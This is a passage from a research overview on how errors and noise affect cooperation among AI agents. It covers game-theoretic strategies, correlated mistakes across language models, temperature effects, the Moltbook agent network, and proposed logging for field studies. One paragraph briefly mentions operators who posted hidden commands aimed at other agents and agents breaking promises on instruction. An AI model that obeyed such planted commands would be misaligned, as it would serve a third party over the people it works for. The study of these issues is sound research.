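In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoff in the round itself is 1.8 in every row, but payoffs in later rounds differ. After a joint error, two tit-for-tat players keep defecting and earn nothing, whereas after a one-sided error they alternate and average 1. Two Pavlov players recover from a joint error in the next round, one round sooner than from a one-sided error. A strategy that looks robust to independent errors may therefore do badly among copies of itself, and one that looks fragile may do well. Shared errors are especially dangerous in groups. Four agents managing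 a common resource all fail in the same round once in 10,000 rounds if their errors are independent, but once in ten rounds if their errors coincide.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that correlated errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Using models from different companies may therefore provide less protection than it seems. But these studies measured wrong answers, and the correlation between accidental defections could be quite different.

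Temperature affects how similarly copies of a model behave. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), copies of the same model played games in which they tried either to match or to avoid matching each other's choices. They matched more often at the lowest temperature and less often at the highest. More randomness could thus make errors more frequent but less likely to coincide.

### Agents in the field

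The largest public record of deployed agents talking to one another comes from Moltbook, a social network opened in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment, mention one another and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses eight months of this activity, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It finds many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities.

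No published field study appears to have measured how noise affects cooperation among deployed agents that exchange messages. Moltbook is poorly suited to such a study because its conversations have no agreed payoffs, so there is no clear way to tell cooperation from defection. Its agents also follow instructions written by people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes operators who used the site for spam and for posts with hidden commands to other agents. If such an agent breaks a promise, its operator may have told it to. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) varied the personality, model and safety rules of agents on Moltbook. The design is useful, but it tests lasting differences between agents rather than noise.

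In a better setting, agents would trade or share a limited resource, and the gains from cheating would be known. The operators would need to keep several kinds of records.

| To measure | What to log |
|---|---|
| Trembles | the action the agent chose and the action that took effect |
| Message noise | each message as sent and as it reached the other agent's context |
| Output randomness | the model version, full context, temperature and hosting settings, so that researchers can rerun the same decision many times |
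| Adaptation | the agent's memory before and after each encounter |
| Retraining | which interactions developers trained on, and how they rewarded them |
| Mutation | which prompt each new prompt came from, and what changed |

The logs would also have to identify both partners and record what each gained, so that researchers could follow a pair after an error and check whether agents running on the same model erred together. If operators chose their own settings, even complete logs would not establish cause and effect, because operators who choose a high temperature probably differ in other ways too. Researchers could solve this problem by assigning temperatures at random and closing the message channel in a random subset of encounters.
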